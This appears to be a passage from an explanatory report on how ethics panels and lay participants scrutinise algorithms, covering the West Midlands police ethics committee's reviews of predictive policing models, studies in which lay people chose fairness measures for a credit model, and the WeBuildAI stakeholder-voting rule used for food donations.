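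Another member asked about a figure of roughly 60%, which seemed to mean that the tool would miss many cases. The team answered that 60.6% was the recall, the share of true cases that the tool finds, and that only 17.02% of cases would go unidentified. But a tool that finds 60.6% of true cases misses the other 39.4%, so the member's concern was justified. The 17% may have been the missed cases as a share of everything the team tested.

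The same member had asked the police to explain results as numbers of people in a group of a stated size. The team offered a template: out of N people, the tool would identify X, of whom Y would be wrongly identified, and it would miss Z. The committee included the template in its advice. The change was useful because anyone filling in Z would have had to count the missed cases properly.

### Predicting a first violent offence

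The same national project had a more ambitious tool called Most Serious Violence. According to West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019), it would predict which people already known to the police would commit their first serious offence with a gun or knife in the next 24 months. The inputs included how often someone had offended, been a victim or appeared in an intelligence report, and how closely they were connected to people charged with serious violence. The team said the inputs describing past behaviour used no information about race or location.

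The team argued that the police needed to know who was at risk in order to offer help early, and that officers would treat a score as one piece of information among several. It expected little effect on privacy because the police already held the data. It described the tool as nearly ready for use.

By the following spring the team had found coding errors that made the model unviable. A police representative later told Oswald and colleagues that the team had been presenting a figure of 54% for predictions from West Midlands data, and that the committee kept replying that this was not good enough. The true figure was much lower. Oswald puts the model's precision at 38% at best, so at least 62 of every 100 people it flagged would not have gone on to commit such an offence.

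In spring 2020 the committee chose option E and asked the team to consider whether police data could support predictions of violence at all. One member warned that an inaccurate model could lead to coercive measures against young people without reasonable grounds. In July the committee recommended against proceeding with the project, mainly because the predictions were too poor but also because it had too few safeguards against coercive interventions. The police shelved it, partly for this reason. The whole national project lost its funding in September 2022, and its staff deleted the data the next month, according to West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 09.11.22* (2023).

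The police team found the errors in the code, which the committee had no means of finding itself. But the committee had objected to the model's accuracy even when the reported figure was too high, and its later advice mattered because the team was already reworking the model. It is harder to say what the committee would have done about a model that worked, because this one performed poorly. Similarly, poor results in Amsterdam meant that the alderman never had to decide whether he would accept a fair algorithm.

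### Scoring known offenders

The Integrated Offender Management tool, which the lab built for local units that supervise offenders, has two parts. One gives each offender a harm score based on how recent, frequent and severe their crimes are, and on drug misuse and police intelligence. The other estimates the probability that an offender will move on to high-harm crime within two years, and flags those whose probability is above 0.6.

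The committee asked whether any of the inputs was a proxy for ethnicity. The lab ran a statistical test and reported that the inputs could not identify a person's ethnic group. Members also objected to using stop-and-search records. A search that finds nothing is mainly a record of an officer's suspicion, and the police stop some groups far more often than others. The lab removed searches without a positive result, and a police representative said that the model performed no worse. The briefing papers confirm the removal, making it one of the best-documented changes that followed the committee's questions.

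Neither step shows that the tool makes equally many mistakes about each ethnic group, because error rates can still differ where base rates do. The performance figures in the 2024 study cover all offenders together. For September 2021 to April 2022, they were:

- accuracy (the share of all classifications that were correct): 92%;
- sensitivity (the share of true cases flagged): 75%;
- specificity (the share of other people correctly passed over): 93%;
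- precision: 38%.

These four figures fit together only if about 5.4% of the offenders were true cases. For every 1,000 offenders, the results would then look like this:

| | Moved on to high-harm crime | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 41 | 66 | 107 |
| Not flagged | 13 | 880 | 893 |
| Total | 54 | 946 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is 7%, but the false discovery rate is 62%. Accuracy is almost useless as a measure here, since a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 946 people and score higher than the model. A flag still raises the estimated chance of high-harm crime from about 5% to 38%, but an officer who treats everyone flagged as dangerous will be wrong about most of them.

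Precision had fallen since the first tests, while the other three figures had hardly changed. A lower base rate would have this effect. If 100 of the 1,000 offenders had moved on to high-harm crime, the same model would have flagged 75 of them and 63 others, for a precision of 54%. The lab noted that few people had moved on to high-harm crime during one of the periods it examined, so the model may not have become any worse at telling which offenders would do so.

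In April 2019 the committee praised the lab for trying to avoid wrongly identifying people as future high-harm offenders. But Oswald and colleagues found no record that members commented on the fall in precision when they received the evaluation in November 2022, or later. They take this as a sign of how hard it is to interpret a change in such figures. That seems right, because the committee had objected to 54% precision in another model but apparently did not comment on 38% in this one.

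In 2022, members discussed a recommendation from the lab's internal evaluation to add data on people whom the police suspected but had not charged. The evaluation recommended this partly because offender managers already used such information. The lab also hoped that a rebuilt model would be more precise and would include people who officers had complained were missing. Committee members thought that adding the data would change the nature of "offender" management.

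Committee members were still discussing it in June 2024. Some worried about the presumption of innocence and about a large rise in the number of people flagged as high-risk, and the committee asked when the tool might flag someone on suspicion alone. Better figures would not resolve the worry about the presumption of innocence, because a person can object to a score based on unproven suspicion even if it predicts crime well, much as Amsterdam's council objected to the use of a person's age.

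This issue's history also shows how hard it is to measure a committee's influence. One member remembered that the committee had advised the lab to use only data on people who had been charged. A lab or police representative, however, remembered that the original model had been limited to such people because this seemed more ethical. The papers suggest that the original model never included people who were only suspects, so the committee may have confirmed a decision the lab had already made.

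### How much the committee changed

Several police representatives said they had changed projects on the committee's advice, and one could not recall ever ignoring a recommendation. One committee member thought the committee improved almost everything it considered. Another disagreed, saying the lab often did not understand the objections and made revisions that failed to address them.

Some of the committee's influence came before its meetings. A lab representative described telling colleagues in the force that the lab would not put a proposal to the committee in the terms they had used. This kind of influence is not recorded in the minutes. It depends on the committee being permanent, so a panel that met only once could not have had it.

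Police representatives and committee members also disagreed about what the committee may ask. Police representatives complained that members sometimes questioned whether the police should do something at all, such as use drones, when the chief constable had already decided to do it. They thought the committee should advise on how to do it. Committee members replied that they could not judge a tool without knowing what officers would do with its output. Oswald found that members regularly asked about this, especially when an intervention might be coercive or stigmatising. The same prediction could lead to a home visit from a youth worker or from a police search team.

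One police representative thought that the committee paid too much attention to privacy and discrimination and too little to the harm a tool might prevent. The 2024 study partly supports this. The police have legal duties to protect people's lives and to protect them from inhuman treatment. The researchers found only one explicit reference to the right to life in the published minutes, but also only one to the right to a fair trial, which matters a great deal when a model predicts who will offend. The minutes are summaries, so members may have discussed both rights without naming them.

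### Community members, technical language and tracking

Oswald and colleagues interviewed ten community representatives who worked with groups concerned with race, disability, LGBTQ+ people, religion, mental health and youth justice. None had taken part in the committee's work, and most did not know it existed. One interviewee said they would be surprised if anyone had read the online minutes. The researchers had trouble recruiting interviewees and relied mostly on advocacy groups, so other residents may have different views.

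A committee member said that it had tried to recruit a more diverse membership and had struggled. The work is unpaid, and it competes with other police panels where residents can see what they achieve, such as those that review videos of stop and search. Some of the representatives feared that they would not follow a technical discussion. Committee and police interviewees thought this mattered little, because they wanted lay members for their knowledge of local life. (Whether panels should consist of experts or of the people affected is a wider question.)

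The experts also had trouble following. In April 2019 they asked how the lab turned written police records into inputs for the offender model. At the next meeting the lab produced a list that included thirteen inputs with labels such as "topic1_max_value". The committee later recruited more statisticians and data scientists, and one original member reported no longer needing to understand some of the technical material. The new recruits made meetings easier, but only a few people were left to scrutinize the numbers. Oswald and colleagues recommended setting aside time for technical discussion and helping all members understand the performance measures.

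The arrangement was weakest after the committee had given its advice. Projects came back to the committee irregularly, and members often did not know whether the police had started using a tool or how it had affected people. One member thought there was a "tiny chance" that some projects were going ahead without anyone telling the committee. The researchers found no public document that showed, for each project, whether the police had followed the committee's recommendations.

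According to West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Wednesday 1st July 2020* (2020), the lab proposed a model to predict the number and rough location of knife crimes over the next four weeks. Members asked whether the police would use it to justify section 60 orders, which let officers search people in a given area without reasonable suspicion. They worried that the model could stigmatise communities, and that its predictions could become self-fulfilling if extra officers were sent to an area and recorded more crime there. They voted unanimously for option E and asked for more information about bias in the data and how the police would respond to a prediction.

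In December 2025 West Midlands Police named four machine-learning models it was using to make predictions. One of them forecasts knife crime affecting young people in each square kilometre over a four-week period, and helps the force decide where to patrol. It seems to have developed from the 2020 proposal. A resident who wanted to know how the lab had answered the committee's two questions would have to search several years of minutes.

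### The successor panel and Cambridgeshire

The committee is now called the Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel, and it produces an annual report, as Oswald and colleagues recommended. West Midlands PCC's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* describes several reviews, including one of Andi-Esra, a chatbot that answers calls to 101, the police non-emergency number. Members wanted callers to be told that they were not talking to a person, and the police made this change. Members were also worried about callers with language difficulties and people who should have dialled 999, the emergency number. The police changed the design so that callers could bypass the chatbot and speak to a human.

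The panel was more doubtful about a model that would estimate the probability that a past perpetrator or victim of stalking or harassment would go on to commit or suffer a high-harm crime. Members feared large numbers of false positives and false negatives, and thought that people might see the model as predictive policing. They asked the police to bring the model back after more development. A false positive could bring police attention to someone who was no danger, and a false negative could leave a victim without protection.

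In these reviews, the panel's advice is easiest to follow when it asks the police to add something to a tool they already want, such as a notice or a way to reach a human. Advice on a predictive model is harder to follow because the model raises questions about whose errors matter, which no redesign can fully answer.

Other forces are setting up similar bodies. In October 2025, Bedfordshire PCC advertised for members of a panel that would review AI before deployment and advise on proposed investments in it. In August 2026, Cambridgeshire PCC sought members for the county's first such panel, inviting people with a community perspective or expertise in AI, law, ethics, security, safeguarding or policing. Elworthy (2026) reported on the panel that November in *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI*. Like the West Midlands committee, it will only advise, but its members will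 help revise its draft terms of reference, and the commissioner's office has promised to record feedback and monitor any resulting actions. If the office does this, Cambridgeshire will start with a form of tracking that the West Midlands committee lacked for years.

Local panels may soon have less to review, because the UK government has proposed that a new National Police Service buy technology for all forces. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology on 25 November 2026 (*New inquiry*, 2026). Oswald has argued for a national review system based on the West Midlands model, with clear rules on which projects it covers and an audit of whether police follow its advice.

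### Whether review makes bad tools respectable

Liberty, a British civil liberties organisation, has called on the police to stop using predictive programs altogether. For anyone who holds this view, an ethics committee can do harm even when its advice is good, because removing the worst data and adding a few safeguards makes it easier to defend a tool that the police should never have built. The public may also take the committee's existence as proof that someone has dealt with the ethical problems.

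The team behind the violence model gave this objection some support. Its 2019 briefing note argued for using the model partly because there was an "appropriate existing system of oversight, challenge, and review". The team was in effect citing scrutiny as a reason for approval before that scrutiny had finished and before anyone had reported the coding errors. The panel's annual report also lists Liberty among the organisations whose publications have featured the panel favourably, although praising a committee is not the same as endorsing the tools it reviews. The report also cites praise from the 2024 study without mentioning that two panel members helped write that study.

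Oswald accepts part of the objection. She writes that the committee has put pressure on the force to improve, but has also given "a certain level of validation" to the projects that went ahead. She adds that it lacks both the remit and the resources to challenge the idea behind many of these tools, which is to assess people's risk and intervene before they do anything. Members can say that a particular model is too inaccurate, but they are badly placed to conclude that the police should give up prediction.

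The committee's defence is that it can say no to police projects, and that projects have stopped after it did. The chief constable could deploy tools without consulting anyone, and then perhaps nobody outside the force would have questioned the stop-and-search data. Oswald argues that members must also consider the consequences of not using data analysis, since the police fail people when they miss a victim of violence or exploitation.

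This is a good answer for tools that the police would use anyway. It is weaker for tools that they would hesitate to use without the committee's approval, and there seem to be some. One police representative complained to Oswald and colleagues that some of the lab's finished products were not in use because people were waiting for permission, although the committee has no power to give or refuse it. The delay shows that the committee can restrain the police in practice, so a favourable opinion can help to put a tool into use.

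## Lay people set fairness criteria for a credit model

Researchers at the University of Glasgow and the technology company Fujitsu have tested whether people with no training can choose a fairness measure. It is reasonable to doubt that they can, since even the West Midlands committee, most of whose members are experts, sometimes had trouble following the technical material. In a series of studies published since 2023, the researchers asked members of the public to judge a model that rates loan applicants. Earlier studies had asked narrower questions. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2018) studied which facts about a person people thought an algorithm could fairly use, and Srivastava and colleagues (2019) showed people the predictions of two models and asked which one discriminated more.

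### Marking decisions as unfair

One approach asks participants only to judge individual decisions, not to choose a fairness measure. In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) recruited 58 people online and gave them 20 minutes with a model trained on 70,000 past loans. Participants could look through 1,000 applications, mark any decision as fair or unfair, and move sliders to change how much each fact about the applicant should count.

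The researchers then turned these marks into training data. If a participant marked a rejection as unfair, the researchers added that application to the training set as an acceptance. They added acceptances marked as unfair as rejections, and kept decisions marked as fair unchanged. In other versions, they used only the unfair marks or also included the slider settings. They retrained one model on everybody's feedback and a separate model for each participant.

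Retraining on everybody's feedback lowered accuracy only slightly, from 66.6% to 65.0% at worst, but the gains in fairness were also small. To compare approval rates, the researchers divided the lowest group's rate by the highest group's, so that 1 means equality. The ratio rose from 0.76 to 0.77 for gender, from 0.65 to at most 0.68 for marital status, and from 0.46 to 0.47 for age. The model also approved more similar shares of each group's reliable borrowers. But retraining slightly widened the gap between men and women in how reliable an approval was, the kind of trade-off that Chouldechova's identity describes.

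About a quarter of participants gave feedback that made men's and women's approval rates less equal in their own models, and the researchers found no sign that a participant's age, gender or ethnicity made a difference. Many seem to have had concerns other than gender equality. Of the 49 people who moved sliders, 39 changed the weight of car ownership, cutting it by 63% on average, while only 28 changed the weight of gender.

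These participants could not see what their feedback did to the model. Taka and colleagues therefore ran another study, with 66 people and less training data, in which the model retrained after each complaint and the screen showed updated fairness figures. When they combined all the complaints, the ratio of approval rates rose from 0.71 to 0.75 for marital status but fell from 0.85 to 0.83 for gender and from 0.68 to 0.63 for age. With the slider changes included, it fell to 0.78 for gender and 0.53 for age. (The paper describes the result for gender as still above 0.8, a common legal benchmark, but that holds only without the slider changes.)

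The participants did not necessarily judge badly. Before they started, 31 of the 66 had said that fairness meant treating people the same whether or not the law protects them, and 25 had chosen a definition about not disadvantaging protected groups. Someone who wants everyone treated the same has no particular reason to bring two groups' approval rates closer together. Participants also complained that they had too little time. Many judged the same applications, so the combined data may have contained contradictory judgments about the same people.

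A bigger problem is that participants mark decisions "unfair" without giving a reason. A participant may have objected to the role of gender, to the role of car ownership, or to a decision that looked mistaken, and the retraining treats all these objections alike.

### Choosing between eight measures

*EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2024) asked 18 potential borrowers to choose between fairness measures themselves. (EARN stands for explain, ask, review and negotiate.) The participants were aged 18 to 47, and none had a background in AI. Each spent an hour with a researcher and an interactive program that explained eight fairness measures and applied them to a simple credit model, using 1,000 German loan records. Participants ranked their three favourite measures and said how much unfairness they would tolerate.

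Three measures received nearly all the first places:

- **Conditional statistical parity** (7 people) compares two groups' approval rates among applicants who are alike in some relevant way, such as savings or length of employment.
- **Counterfactual fairness** (6 people) is the share of applicants whose result stays the same when someone changes only their recorded gender, age or foreign-worker status.
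- **Consistency** (5 people) is the extent to which applicants get the same result as the five applicants most similar to them.

No participant put demographic parity first, although Luo and colleagues describe it as the measure that AI researchers use most. It compares only approval rates between groups, much as the Amsterdam measure compared the share of each group that was flagged.

A screen from the group's next study, *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025), shows why the choice matters. It showed participants the model's ratings of 200 test applicants, sorted by gender and length of employment. The bottom row is the sum of the three employment bands.

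| Length of employment | Men rated good | Women rated good |
|---|---|---|
| Over 4 years | 74 of 81 (91%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| 1 to 4 years | 33 of 41 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Under 1 year or unemployed | 17 of 23 (74%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Everyone | 124 of 145 (86%) | 46 of 55 (84%) |

Men did slightly better overall, but women were ahead in two of the three employment bands and less than one percentage point behind in the other. This is possible because more than half of the men had been in their jobs for over four years, compared with about a quarter of the women. The gaps are tiny, but larger ones could arise in the same way. Someone who thinks it is fair for lenders to reward long employment will see no unfairness to women in the bands. Someone who thinks women have shorter spells of employment because they do more of the childcare may care more about the bottom row.

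A participant in the EARN study, who had no training in the subject, raised much the same objection, that employment and credit history may themselves depend on age. Comparing only people with the same history could then hide a disadvantage. This is a good criticism of the most popular measure.

Counterfactual fairness can miss differences in how a model treats groups. These studies calculated it by changing an applicant's recorded gender and leaving everything else alone, so a model with no gender input scores 100%. Amsterdam's Smart Check had no nationality input, so it would have scored 100% on nationality while wrongly flagging non-Dutch applicants far more often than Dutch ones. One EARN participant made a similar point, saying that changing the recorded facts made little difference but that the difference between age groups was visible.

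### How three teams reached agreement

For the negotiation, the researchers formed three teams of six and put people with similar preferences on different teams. One person did not turn up. Each team had to agree unanimously on an existing fairness measure or on a new one that reconciled its members' views.

One team voted to eliminate options until only counterfactual fairness and conditional statistical parity were left, then split three to three. A supporter of counterfactual fairness objected that, under group measures, one of two applicants with the same income could get a loan because of their group. A supporter of conditional statistical parity thought that looking only at individuals was selfish. The team agreed to use conditional statistical parity first, and counterfactual fairness for a second check when an applicant complained.

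In another team, everyone explained their choices, but nobody changed their mind. A vote also failed because the members would accept only a unanimous result. They broke the deadlock by adopting conditional statistical parity, followed by both counterfactual fairness and consistency.

In the remaining team, two members did much of the arguing. One wanted to start by comparing people with similar jobs and finances. The other wanted to remove the influence of age, gender and foreign-worker status first, and persuaded the rest of the team. The team put counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

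All three teams reached unanimous agreement, but people's preferences changed less than that might suggest. One side clearly accepted the other's argument only in the debating team. The other two teams mostly combined measures until everyone could accept the result. This is a sensible way to reach agreement, but a developer who cannot satisfy both measures would still need to know how much of one to give up for the other.

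The participants had also disagreed less at the start than their first choices suggest. Fifteen of the 18 had conditional statistical parity somewhere in their top three. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, it scores 36, consistency 23 and counterfactual fairness 21. (The researchers had a points vote of this kind, called a Borda count, ready in case the talks broke down.)

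Consistency would thus have scored slightly higher than counterfactual fairness, but two of the three teams left it out. A member of one of those teams argued that consistency would require them to explain what makes two applicants similar, whereas anyone can understand changing "male" to "female". According to Luo and colleagues, this person had not fully understood the point when working alone. Discussion can therefore improve people's understanding of a measure even when it does not bring them closer to agreement.

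### Features, measures and thresholds

Experts normally decide which features (facts about people) to check for bias when assessing a model, which measure to use and how large a deviation to allow. In the 2025 study, Luo and colleagues let lay people make all these decisions, in individual sessions of nearly two hours. They recruited 30 participants, but the latest version of the paper analyses the choices of only 26. The other four were more interested in which facts the model should use to judge whether someone could repay than in how its decisions affected different groups.

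Experts who use the German loan records usually check three features for fairness: age, gender and foreign-worker status. Participants checked six on average, and together they chose 19 of the 20 available, all but the size of the loan. Gender and foreign-worker status were the most popular, with 21 people each, followed by age with 20, so lay opinion overlapped a good deal with expert practice. But 15 people also chose whether the applicant had a registered telephone, 12 chose the number of dependents, and 10 chose the purpose of the loan. One participant called the telephone question "nonsense", and another thought nobody should prejudge what people borrow for.

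Most participants chose measures to suit the feature, and 20 of the 26 used more than one. For example, one woman chose consistency for credit history and conditional statistical parity for gender. She chose equal opportunity, which compares the chances of approval among people who are actually creditworthy, for foreign workers, and made up her own combination for the purpose of the loan. Participants paired a measure with a feature 128 times. They never chose demographic parity, and in 28 of the pairings they designed their own measure, usually by requiring two or more existing measures at once.

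The participants' reasoning was not always sound. One who combined counterfactual fairness with consistency thought a model that met one would also meet the other. But a model can ignore gender and still approve one applicant while rejecting a very similar one who falls just below the cutoff. The researchers judged that everyone had understood the task, but they based this on hearing participants think aloud rather than on a test.

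### Criteria that participants wrote themselves

Luo, Ghanta and colleagues published their next study, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, in February 2026. They asked 18 people what fairness meant to them before showing them any measures. They then presented the eight standard measures as examples and helped participants turn their ideas into criteria that a computer could check, sometimes writing the code on the spot.

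The participants produced 47 criteria, and only 15 of these used a standard measure as it stood. In plain words, some of the criteria were:

- Among people with good credit, unskilled workers should be as likely as everyone else to get a good rating.
- Changing an applicant's gender should not change the rating, and men and women should get good ratings at the same rate.
- Among people with bad credit who want a short loan, foreign workers should be as likely as others to get a good rating.
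- The model should not give bad ratings to too many people with good credit, whatever group they belong to.
- Developers should train the model without gender, foreign-worker status or telephone registration.
- Credit history should count for more than any other fact, savings should also count, and gender and age should count for nothing.

Some participants also defined the groups differently. Experts who use these records usually protect applicants under 25, but one participant wanted to protect those over 65 as well.

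Eighteen of the criteria, from 12 people, were rules about which facts the model may use and how much each may count. None of the eight standard measures directly covers such rules. The four people whom the researchers left out of the 2025 analysis wanted something similar, and so did Amsterdam's council when it objected to the use of year of birth. These rules are attractive because anyone can understand them without arithmetic. But leaving out a fact does not guarantee equal results, as with the school in Amsterdam's handbook. The participant who also demanded equal ratings for men and women guarded against unequal results.

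No lender could adopt everyone's criteria, because some of them conflict. One participant wanted the model to prefer someone borrowing for a business over an otherwise identical person borrowing for a television, but several people in the 2025 study had wanted to protect borrowers from judgements about what they planned to buy. Both positions are clear, so explaining the measures better would not resolve the disagreement.

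At the end, the participants scored an average of 89 out of 100 on ten multiple-choice questions about fairness. At least one participant gave accuracy a lower priority because the supposedly correct ratings came from bank staff who might have been biased. Lighthouse Reports raised the same doubt about the caseworkers' labels in Amsterdam.

These results show that lay people can do this work under good conditions. The sessions lasted about 95 minutes, with a researcher on hand throughout. Eleven of the 18 participants had master's degrees, and five had backgrounds in computing, though not in AI. There was no test at the start, so nobody knows how much they learned from the session. A panel of welfare recipients with a briefing paper and one evening meeting would probably find the work much harder.

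### How strict the thresholds are

In all three studies, Luo and colleagues found that lay people wanted strict limits on unfairness. Participants in the EARN study would tolerate an average gap of 9 percentage points between two groups, or 13 points between subgroups such as young women and older men. In the 2025 study, the average limit was 6% for counterfactual fairness on age and 3.2% for equalised odds on foreign-worker status. Equalised odds requires foreign workers and other applicants to have equal chances of approval, both among people with good credit and among people with bad credit. Luo and colleagues contrast these figures with a common industry standard of about 10% and a legal benchmark of 20%. Most limits in the 2026 study were between 0 and 20%.

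The contrast with the law is less clear because the legal benchmark is a ratio. The lower approval rate must be at least four-fifths of the higher one, so a lender that approves 30% of one group and 24% of another just passes, although the gap is only six percentage points. The benchmark also applies to plain approval rates, which nobody in the 2025 study chose to compare.

Some strict limits are also much easier to meet than others. A limit of 5% on counterfactual fairness allows the result to change for one applicant in twenty, and developers can reduce this to zero by deleting the input. Keeping a gap in error rates below 3.2 points is far harder, especially if the model must satisfy several other measures at once.

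A model can break a strict limit by chance alone when it is tested on few people. Suppose a model gives every man and every woman the same 85% chance of a good rating, and a lender tests it on 145 men and 55 women, as in the table above. The shares of men and women who get good ratings will differ by more than five points in over a third of such tests. Among the 15 women who had been employed for over four years, changing one decision moves the rate by almost seven points. A lender could solve this by testing thousands of applicants, but it would still face the conflicts between measures.

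The wording of the question probably lowered the answers. In 2025 the researchers asked for "the maximum level of unfairness you are willing to accept" and explained that 0% meant a perfectly fair result. Few people like to say that they accept unfairness. The published wording does not mention the possible downsides of a strict limit, such as more loans that end in default or more rejections of people who would have repaid. Even so, half of the 26 participants deliberately allowed some unfairness.

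### Explanations, loans and lenders

The explanations may also have influenced which measures people preferred. Everyone in the EARN study saw the same ones, so the study cannot show whether different explanations would have changed their choices. For the 2025 study, the researchers added descriptions of each measure's strengths and weaknesses, based partly on what earlier lay participants had said. The repeated popularity of some measures is therefore only weak confirmation of the earlier result. A better test would explain the measures differently to different groups and compare their choices.

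Nobody in these studies was waiting for a loan decision from the model. In 2025 the researchers chose not to tell participants how it would rate them, because people tend to think a system fairer when it favours them. This probably made their judgements more detached, but members of a real panel might well know how the system had treated them. The EARN teams also consisted entirely of potential borrowers, so nobody had to worry about the bank's losses, and a loan officer might have objected to some of the agreements.

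A lender that wanted to use such judgements would have to combine them. Luo and colleagues suggest either adopting the most popular pairings of feature and measure, each with its most common threshold, or letting people negotiate, which they admit is hard with many participants. Choosing by popularity would be quick, but it would drop concerns that only a few people raised. The researchers also warn that it might not protect anyone against a prejudice that most participants share.

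## A food charity's allocation rule built from stakeholders' votes

The credit studies left open how to combine many people's judgements into one rule. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Texas at Austin had already tried one method with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes on surplus food. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of their own judgement, and how the models then voted on where to send each donation. This was the fullest early attempt to turn stakeholders' views of fairness into a working rule, though the charity now uses a simpler tool that seems to involve no voting.

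### The charity and its 23 voters

Grocers, caterers and other donors call 412 Food Rescue when they have food about to expire. A dispatcher chooses a food pantry, shelter or other non-profit to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. At the time of the study, a dispatcher could have more than 100 donations to place on a busy day and often chose whichever organisation was convenient. As a result, 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to spread the food more evenly, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending more food to places with greater need could mean longer drives.

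The researchers recruited 23 participants, mostly through the charity's mailing list: three staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. The three staff were everyone at the charity who oversaw the matching. The work took a year, and 15 participants finished it. The pantries' clients had no vote, and the researchers relied on pantry staff to speak for them. (Who is entitled to a vote at all is a wider question.)

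Participants judged possible recipients by eight factors:

- travel time from the donor;
- number of clients served each month;
- access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood;
- median household income there;
- poverty rate there;
- weeks since the organisation's last donation;
- number of donations in the past three months;
- whether the food was a common type, such as bread, or a less common one, such as meat.

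Stakeholders had named these factors in earlier interviews, but the researchers chose the final set, keeping those that came up most often and had reliable data. They left out each organisation's type and address because these might indicate the clients' race, age or gender.

### From choices to a model

In the first session, each participant saw 40 to 50 random pairs of recipients and chose which one in each pair should get a donation. A program then estimated how much weight the person gave each factor. The resulting model scores a recipient by multiplying each factor by its weight and adding the results.

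Suppose someone's weights are 3 for poverty and −2 for travel time, with both factors on a scale from 0 to 1. A distant pantry in a poor area (poverty 0.8, travel 0.9) scores 2.4 − 1.8 = 0.6. A nearby pantry in a richer area (poverty 0.3, travel 0.1) scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The nearby pantry ranks higher, but the scores are so close that, under the model, this person would choose the distant one almost half the time.

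In the second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules for the same factors. Thirteen of them then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned models. In the third session, participants looked at their learned model and their written rule without being told which was which, and chose the one that better represented their beliefs. Ten of the 15 chose the learned model and five chose the written rule. On 50 new pairs, the learned models predicted an average of 83% of people's answers and the written rules 78%, but one volunteer's learned model predicted only 56%.

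### How the models vote

When a donation comes in, every model ranks all the eligible recipients. The Borda count, the points-based voting method that the EARN researchers had kept as a fallback, combines the rankings. With three recipients, each ranking gives two points to the first, one to the second and none to the last.

In an invented example, staff, recipients and volunteers rank three pantries, X, Y and Z.

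| Group | Ranking | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | X, Y, Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipients | Y, Z, X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Volunteers | Z, Y, X | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total, equal weights** | | 2 | **4** | 3 |
| **Total, staff count five times** | | **10** | 8 | 3 |

Y wins with equal weights because nobody ranks it last. If staff count five times, X wins, although the other two groups both rank it last. X overtakes Y once the staff's weight is more than three times that of each other group. The winner changes even though nobody's opinion of the pantries has, so setting the weights is a decision about fairness, just as choosing a fairness measure is.

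At 412 Food Rescue, the participants decided for themselves how much each group's vote should count. All but one thought that a group's influence should depend on its role. On average they gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. They gave staff the most because staff knew the whole operation. Nearly everyone, including the donors, gave donors the least or joint least, because donors have no further part once the food leaves their premises.

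Each group divided its votes equally among its members. The three staff therefore had about 15 votes each out of 100, and each recipient organisation had three, although the staff as a group had only about twice the recipients' total weight. If the example used the real group weights and left out donors, Y would still win, with 113 points to 92 for X and 62 for Z.

Staff were only three of the 15 people who finished the study, so they did not impose this arrangement. But the participants' reason for it applies better to questions of fact than to value judgements. Dispatchers know best how long a drive takes or whether a pantry can store meat. That does not mean they know best how many extra miles are worth driving to reach a poorer neighbourhood, and the groups differed on this. Staff tended to give travel time and the date of the last donation much more weight than anything else, while the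 other groups weighted most factors about equally. One volunteer who saw the staff's models trusted the charity less afterwards, though she still thought the algorithm was fair because everyone had helped build it.

### Virtual democracy and prediction errors

The general method is called virtual democracy. Because people can't vote on every decision, its designers learn a model of each voter's preferences and use the models to predict the votes. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) applied the method to self-driving cars with failed brakes in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They used 18 million choices about whom to spare, made by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website. A car in an emergency has no time to run a million models, so the researchers averaged them into one. They proved that almost any reasonable voting rule picks the same winner with an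 averaged model of this kind.

A food charity has few voters and can wait five seconds for an answer, so each voter's model can vote separately. The voting rule then matters, partly because the models make mistakes. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2020) looked for a rule that would usually give the same result with predicted rankings as with people's true ones. They proved that under the Borda count, if two options' average scores are far enough apart, the chance that prediction errors put them in the wrong order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also proved that rules based on pairwise majorities, which put one option above another whenever most voters do, lack this guarantee.

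Suppose 100 people rank ten pantries. Fifty-two put A first and B second, and 48 put B first and A last, so A beats B by 52 votes to 48. Suppose also that each person's model swaps neighbouring pantries 10% of the time. About five of the 52 models will wrongly rank B above A, but hardly any of the other 48 will make the opposite mistake, because A and B are at opposite ends of those lists. A majority rule then wrongly favours B, by about 53 votes to 47. Under the Borda count, B leads by 848 points to 468 with the true rankings and by about 853 to 463 with the predicted ones, so the errors don't change the result.

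This is a good reason to use the Borda count with imperfect models, but it does not show that the result is fair. In the example, the pantry that 52 of the 100 voters ranked first reliably loses under the Borda count. Someone who thinks a majority should prevail would object to this even if the models were perfect.

The proof also assumes that voters count equally and that their models' errors are random and independent. With the charity's unequal weights, 23 voters average out random errors only about as well as 12 equally weighted voters would, because three people's models carry so much of the weight. If all the models err in the same direction, adding voters will not help.

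### Results against past allocations

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had placed between March and August 2018.

| | Dispatchers | Voting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Gini index (0 = all equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
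| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly than the dispatchers had and sent more of it to poorer areas, over slightly shorter distances. The feared conflict between fairness and efficiency hardly appeared, probably because the dispatchers' usual choices had been neither very fair nor very efficient. Choosing recipients at random would have spread the food even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, but would not have favoured the poorer areas.

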